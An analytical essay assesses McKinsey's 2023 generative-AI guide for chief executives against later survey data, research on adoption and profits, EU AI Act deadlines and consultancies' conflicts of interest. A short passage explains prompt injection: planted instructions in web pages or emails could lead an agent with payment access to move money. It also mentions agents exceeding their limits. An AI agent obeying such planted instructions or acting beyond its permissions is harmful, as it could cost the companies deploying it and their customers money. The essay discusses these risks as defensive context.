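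In the guide's defence, it is written for companies that use AI, not the laboratories that build frontier models. A retailer can't do much about whether a model can explain how to make a pathogen, because the developer decides what goes into the training data, which requests the model refuses and whether to release it. A 17-page introduction also can't cover everything, and a chief executive in 2023 had more immediate use for advice on copyright.

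This defence is sound for catastrophic misuse, with some exceptions. In one of the guide's four examples, a drug company trains a model from scratch, and a company that builds models for biology should consider who else could use them. The other companies could at least ask suppliers what dangerous capabilities they have tested for. The guide already tells executives to choose their technology partners with care, and it could have added this advice in one sentence.

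The defence is now much weaker for loss of control. A person can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an AI agent can issue a refund, delete a file or email a customer before anyone has looked. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026*, which the guide's co-author Roger Roberts helped write, says that companies used to worry about systems saying the wrong thing and must now also worry about them doing the wrong thing, by misusing tools or going beyond their limits.

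Prompt injection, an example in the sidebar, becomes more dangerous when a model can take actions as well as write text. In this attack, a third party slips instructions into something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. With the chatbots of 2023, the usual result was unwanted text. If the model can also make payments, the attack could move money.

Small errors also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each of 20 steps right 99% of the time will complete all 20 without a mistake only about 82% of the time, assuming the errors are independent and it catches none of them. A good agent does catch some, but the company that deploys it still decides which accounts it can reach, how much it can spend and which actions need approval. The developer can't make those decisions for the company. Ordinary errors are reason enough for a company to want a reliable way to switch its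 agents off, even if it doesn't believe in a machine takeover.

### Has practice caught up?

The guide noted that most companies weren't mitigating most of the risks of older AI. They were also slow to address the risks of generative AI. Cybersecurity Dive reported that in McKinsey's 2023 survey, only a third of 913 respondents at organisations using AI said they were working on its security risks, and slightly fewer said they were addressing inaccuracy.

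McKinsey's 2026 trust survey covered about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026. Inaccuracy was a highly relevant risk for 74% of respondents, and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. For almost every risk, fewer respondents were actively mitigating it than considered it relevant. The gap was especially wide for intellectual property and privacy, which were both in the guide's sidebar three years earlier. The respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, so they may well be more alert to these risks than their colleagues.

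The survey supports putting someone clearly in charge of responsible AI. Organisations with clear ownership, particularly through AI governance roles or internal audit and ethics teams, averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level scale of responsible AI practices, compared with 1.8 for those without it. This doesn't prove that appointing someone raises the score, since a company that takes risk seriously will probably both appoint someone and have better practices. McKinsey also found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report an effect of more than 5% on EBIT. This is weak evidence that the spending pays for itself, because companies that can spend that much are large and probably already have ambitious AI projects.

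About 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, about the same as a year earlier. That is reassuring only if companies notice their incidents, and a biased model can reject good applicants for months without producing anything that looks like an incident.

Regulation has become more specific since the guide told executives to keep up with it. The EU published its AI Act in July 2024, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act*. Mills reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) that lawmakers amended the Act to postpone the duties for most of the high-risk systems it lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, until 2 December 2027. The duties, which include risk management and human oversight, haven't changed. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding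 and argues that the amendment mostly bought time.

The delay doesn't cover the duty to tell people when they are interacting with AI, which has applied to companies since 2 August 2026 and directly affects the guide's customer-service bot. A company that repurposes a third-party system for a high-risk use also takes on the heavier obligations of a provider, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could take on these obligations.

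The Act also ranks risks differently from the guide. Its high-risk list leaves out personalised marketing, the guide's example of a high-risk use, but includes software that ranks job applicants, even if that software sends no messages and the employer is satisfied with it.

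## How was the guide received, and did its case for acting quickly hold up?

McKinsey promoted the guide prominently, but independent reviews are scarce. On its web page for chief executives, McKinsey listed the guide ahead of seven of its other articles and called it a "must-read". The firm also published Japanese and Chinese editions. The Chinese edition, *生成式AI* (Chui, Roberts and colleagues, 2023), is subtitled "must-read guide for CEOs".

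Taylor's *McKinsey’s AI thought leader says 70% of jobs can be automated* (Fortune, November 2023) reported on a talk by Sukharevsky and mentioned the guide only to introduce him as a co-author. Sukharevsky said that AI could already automate 70% of employees' tasks and predicted that it would automate half of them within 20 years, although he expected it to help people more than replace them. The headline says "jobs" instead of "tasks", which is a much bigger claim.

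The blogger ndurner called the guide well written and accurate, and noticed its careful wording. The guide says, for example, that generative AI "often" produces unstructured content, a qualifier that leaves room for tools that force a model's output into a fixed format. But ndurner assessed only the explanation of the technology, not the business advice.

The guide contains almost no data, so it offers researchers little to cite. McKinsey's surveys are more useful to them. For example, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues cite the firm's 2025 survey in *Firm Data on AI* (2026) for its estimate that 88% of organisations used AI.

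### Why "a must, not a maybe"?

The authors tell chief executives to treat exploring generative AI as "a must, not a maybe". They argue that the technology can create value in many uses, that the cost and technical demands of starting aren't prohibitive, and that a company that does nothing could quickly fall behind its competitors.

Chui and his coauthors give no evidence for their claim that companies that wait will fall behind. The guide has no example of a company that lost customers by waiting, and no comparison of early and late adopters of any earlier technology. The closest it comes to evidence is a list of release dates, with GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, from which they infer that companies must move fast.

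Frequent model releases can also be a reason to wait. A company that built elaborate checks around a 2023 model may have found a year later that a better model didn't need them, while a rival that waited paid only for the better model. But the rival couldn't buy the experience of staff who had learned the tools' weaknesses and managers who had already tried to reorganise work around the tools.

The rest of the guide is less urgent in tone than the slogan. Chui and his coauthors advise building a basic business case first, accept that some companies will begin with small experiments, and conclude only that a company should get started and learn by doing. This advice is hard to fault, and it doesn't depend on the claim about falling behind. If a trial costs a few thousand dollars, even a modest chance of learning something useful justifies it. The claim matters much more to a company deciding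 whether to spend millions now or wait a year.

### Value in many uses, at a low starting price

The guide's claim about value has held up, though the gains vary widely. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports field experiments at an online retailer where generative AI raised sales in most of the workflows tested, with effects ranging from none detectable to 16.3%. The four successful applications were together worth about $5 per consumer a year, and customers didn't return more products or give lower ratings.

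Respondents to McKinsey's 2026 survey, by Tinkoff and colleagues, also reported gains in many departments. Among those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there. In marketing and sales, 37% reported higher revenue. Most of these changes were small, with cost cuts of 10% or less and revenue gains of 5% or less.

Starting to use AI is also cheap. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 finance executives near the end of 2025. The median company with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger company expected to spend $300,000. Most of the money goes on subscriptions, services and training. Companies that hadn't invested mainly cited immature technology, untrained staff and privacy concerns rather than price.

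A fifth of respondents to McKinsey's survey said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Chui says in the survey report that AI isn't "too cheap to meter" for agentic software development and complex reasoning. The price per token has fallen, but companies' token use has risen faster. If the price halves and use quadruples, for example, the bill doubles. The guide's subscription price of $10–30 a month was therefore a fair indication of the cost of starting to use AI, but a poor one of the cost of giving every engineer an agent.

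### Did companies that waited fall behind?

How many companies waited is hard to say because it depends on what counts as using AI. The strictest measure comes from Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026). *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* used a language model to grade large American companies from 1 (no sign of adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of the business), based on what they wrote about AI in their annual reports.

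| Source | What counts as use | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Regular use in at least one business function | 89% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Any of several AI technologies, including robotics | 69% |
| Yu and colleagues | Grade 4 or 5, meaning at least production use with expected financial results | 21% |
| US Census Bureau, quoted by Yu and colleagues | Use in any business function in the past two weeks | 19.8% |

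The samples also differ. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, while the Census Bureau surveys American businesses of every size. A chief executive who sees only the 89% could easily believe that every other company has already adopted the technology. Even among America's largest listed companies, only about one in five had gone beyond limited use by 2025.

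Profits have risen much less than use. In the McKinsey survey, 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% attributed any EBIT to it. That share had barely changed in a year, even though the share of AI-using organisations that were scaling it rose from 38% to 44%. These are respondents' own estimates, and the sample includes middle managers and junior staff, who may know little about how AI affected their employer's profits.

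Yotzov and colleagues have better evidence on the typical company. Working with central banks and a university, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of them, 89% said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29%.

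That average includes firms that don't use AI. If those firms gained nothing, the firms that use AI gained about 0.42%. For a company with sales of $200,000 per employee, that is $840 per employee after three years, and few companies would lose a market because a rival gained that much.

The estimate is rough because executives chose from broad bands and had to guess what would have happened without AI. They may also have missed gains in quality. But the true effect would have to be many times larger for the typical company that waited to be in trouble.

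Baslandze and colleagues found a larger but still small gain of about 0.6% in 2025 alone. They also found that executives perceived more improvement than their revenue and employment figures implied, which they attribute to revenue taking time to catch up. Executives may also overestimate what AI does for them, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

Light use explains part of the gap between personal productivity and profit. American employees surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used generative AI for about 1.8 hours a week. Even if it doubled their speed during those hours, it would save only 4.5% of a 40-hour week. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also finds that effects in the wider economy are modest compared with those in experiments, probably because companies need time to reorganise.

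The best evidence for moving early comes from Yu and colleagues, who found a J-curve in profit margins. Companies in the early stages of adoption had lower margins than non-adopters, but companies with deep adoption had higher ones. If each company follows that path over time, a company that starts late goes through the dip while rivals that started earlier are already benefiting.

That condition is uncertain, because Yu and colleagues describe a correlation and don't claim that AI caused the higher margins. Two-thirds of the companies with the top two grades are technology companies, many of which were very profitable before ChatGPT. The grading is also partly circular, since the top grade requires AI to be central to a company's financial performance. A company that invested heavily and got nothing back would probably score lower. The study found no link between adoption and revenue per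 employee.

Apple doesn't fit easily with the guide's case for acting quickly. It is the only one of the seven biggest American technology companies not to score a 5 every year since 2023, and Yu and colleagues note that people widely see it as lagging. It still made more than $100 billion in profit in its 2025 financial year. Being late to AI clearly didn't ruin Apple quickly, but few companies have customers as loyal, so others can't safely copy it.

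Waiting was more dangerous for companies whose products AI could make. Yotzov and colleagues cite research finding that ChatGPT reduced demand for freelance writing and translation by 20–50%. A translation agency that ignored generative AI in 2023 made a serious mistake. But buying the same tool as everyone else might not have saved the agency, because its customers could buy it too.

A proper test would compare sales and profits over several years at similar companies, some of which started in 2023 and some in 2025. None of these studies does that, so late starters may still fall behind. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity by another 1.4% over the next three years, and the tools have improved a lot since the survey. But the guide's advice to act quickly was wrong for most companies.

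### What separates the 6 percent?

About 6% of McKinsey's respondents count as high performers, meaning they attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and describe its value as significant. Nearly three-quarters of them say their organisation has fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

Most respondents whose organisations had redesigned workflows were not high performers. There were 92 high performers and 1,429 other respondents. Roughly 67 of the high performers worked in organisations that had redesigned workflows, as did about 357 of the others. High performers therefore made up about 16% of respondents whose organisations had redesigned workflows, compared with about 2% of those whose organisations had not.

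A company that redesigns its workflows is about seven times as likely to be a high performer as one that doesn't, but it will probably still not be one. The redesign may not be the cause of this difference. High performers also spend more on AI and have more committed leaders, and a company already making money from AI has good reason to reorganise around it. A manager who has just led an expensive redesign may also overstate how much it added to profits.

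Defenders of the guide can reply that it predicted this. It warned that many companies would get stuck in "pilot purgatory", running one trial after another without wider use, and told executives to rethink whole business areas instead of pursuing scattered use cases. The warning was right. In 2026, 56% of McKinsey's AI-using respondents still said their organisation was only experimenting or running pilots.

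The argument for speed is also weaker if the returns depend on reorganising work, because a company that starts in 2025 and reorganises well could overtake one that started in 2023 and ran 40 pilots. The guide encourages pilots as the best way to test ideas but doesn't explain when to end one. Before each pilot, a company could set a deadline and the result that would justify continuing, and stop if the pilot didn't reach that result in time.

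Pralong, the head of McKinsey's transformation practice, argued in October 2026 that the gap between use and profit persists because executives assume the approach behind AI's clearest successes will work anywhere. Those successes are in coding and contact centres, which are two of the guide's four examples. He writes that better incentives and data would help, but executives also have to decide who is responsible for the result when a process crosses departments and who has the power to remove a handoff.

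The guide's drug company can also measure and check its work, because laboratory tests can show whether the model picked promising candidates. The bank does worse because, although it can count the hours its relationship managers save on annual reports, it will struggle to show that better-informed managers bring in more business. The experiments in online retail fit the pattern too, since the retailer records every sale and can easily compare customers who saw the AI's work with those who didn't.

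This suggests a different first step for executives from the one in the guide. A company could first measure how long a process takes and how often it goes wrong, then decide whether AI would help. That takes a few weeks, and the measurements are useful even if the company decides AI wouldn't help.

### McKinsey sells the help it recommends

McKinsey earns money when executives act on this kind of advice. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that work related to generative AI would make up about 40% of the firm's business that year. Its QuantumBlack unit had 5,000 employees in late 2023, according to Taylor. The guide has QuantumBlack's name on it and mentions client work in a footnote, but it never states that McKinsey sells help with the changes it recommends.

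This conflict of interest doesn't make the advice wrong. The guide's first example is a cheap subscription that a company can buy without a consultant, and McKinsey wouldn't have advised companies to make a business case first if it only wanted to sell projects. It has also kept publishing survey results that embarrass anyone selling AI.

Those results can still bring in work for Pralong's practice, which sells help with reorganising. That is the obvious next purchase if nearly every company has AI and few make much money from it. The claim about falling behind deserves the most scepticism, because it has the least evidence and puts the most pressure on clients to spend quickly.

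Demand for consultants has grown. Business Report's *How AI is creating a new boom for consultants*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal story, describes OpenAI and Anthropic partnering with McKinsey and other consultancies to bring AI into companies. Many of these companies have experimented with AI but haven't scaled it. The research group Source Global expects spending on technology consultants to rise 8% to $420 billion in 2026, according to *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times.

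Many clients are unhappy all the same. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on dissatisfaction with consultants' AI work, and the complaints have continued. In Source Global's latest survey, only one in three clients said an IT transformation project overseen by outside advisers had been wholly successful. Oliver Dörler, head of AI at Commerzbank, told the Financial Times that consultants often "learn more from us than we learn from them". Several executives said ChatGPT or Claude could take a fraction of the time to produce a market research report almost as good as one from McKinsey or Boston Consulting Group.

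None of this is criticism of the guide, and much of it concerns firms that install large IT systems, such as Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms, more than McKinsey. The one-in-three figure is also hard to interpret without a success rate for projects that companies ran themselves, because big IT projects often disappoint no matter who runs them.

The consultancies reply that they have always adapted. Aiman Ezzat, chief executive of Capgemini, said his firm would need three or four times as many people if it still worked as it did 20 years ago. Clients also want help choosing among new tools, defending against AI-assisted attacks and getting employees to use AI well. Some still turn to consultants for their hardest decisions. Volkswagen recently hired McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group while considering up to 100,000 job cuts.

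Lieven Van der Veken, who co-wrote McKinsey's 2026 survey, writes that many leaders used to assume that moving quickly meant finding the right outside partner, and now ask what they need to build AI tools themselves. The guide had encouraged the older view by presenting partnerships as a way to move faster. In the survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because it could build the equivalent with coding agents.

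Some clients want to change how they pay. Greg Meyers, the technology chief at Bristol Myers Squibb, has pressed advisers to replace hourly billing with fixed prices or fees that depend on performance. Performance fees would reduce the conflict of interest, because a consultant who recommended a useless project would share the loss. But the client and the consultant would first have to agree on how much of any rise in profit came from AI.
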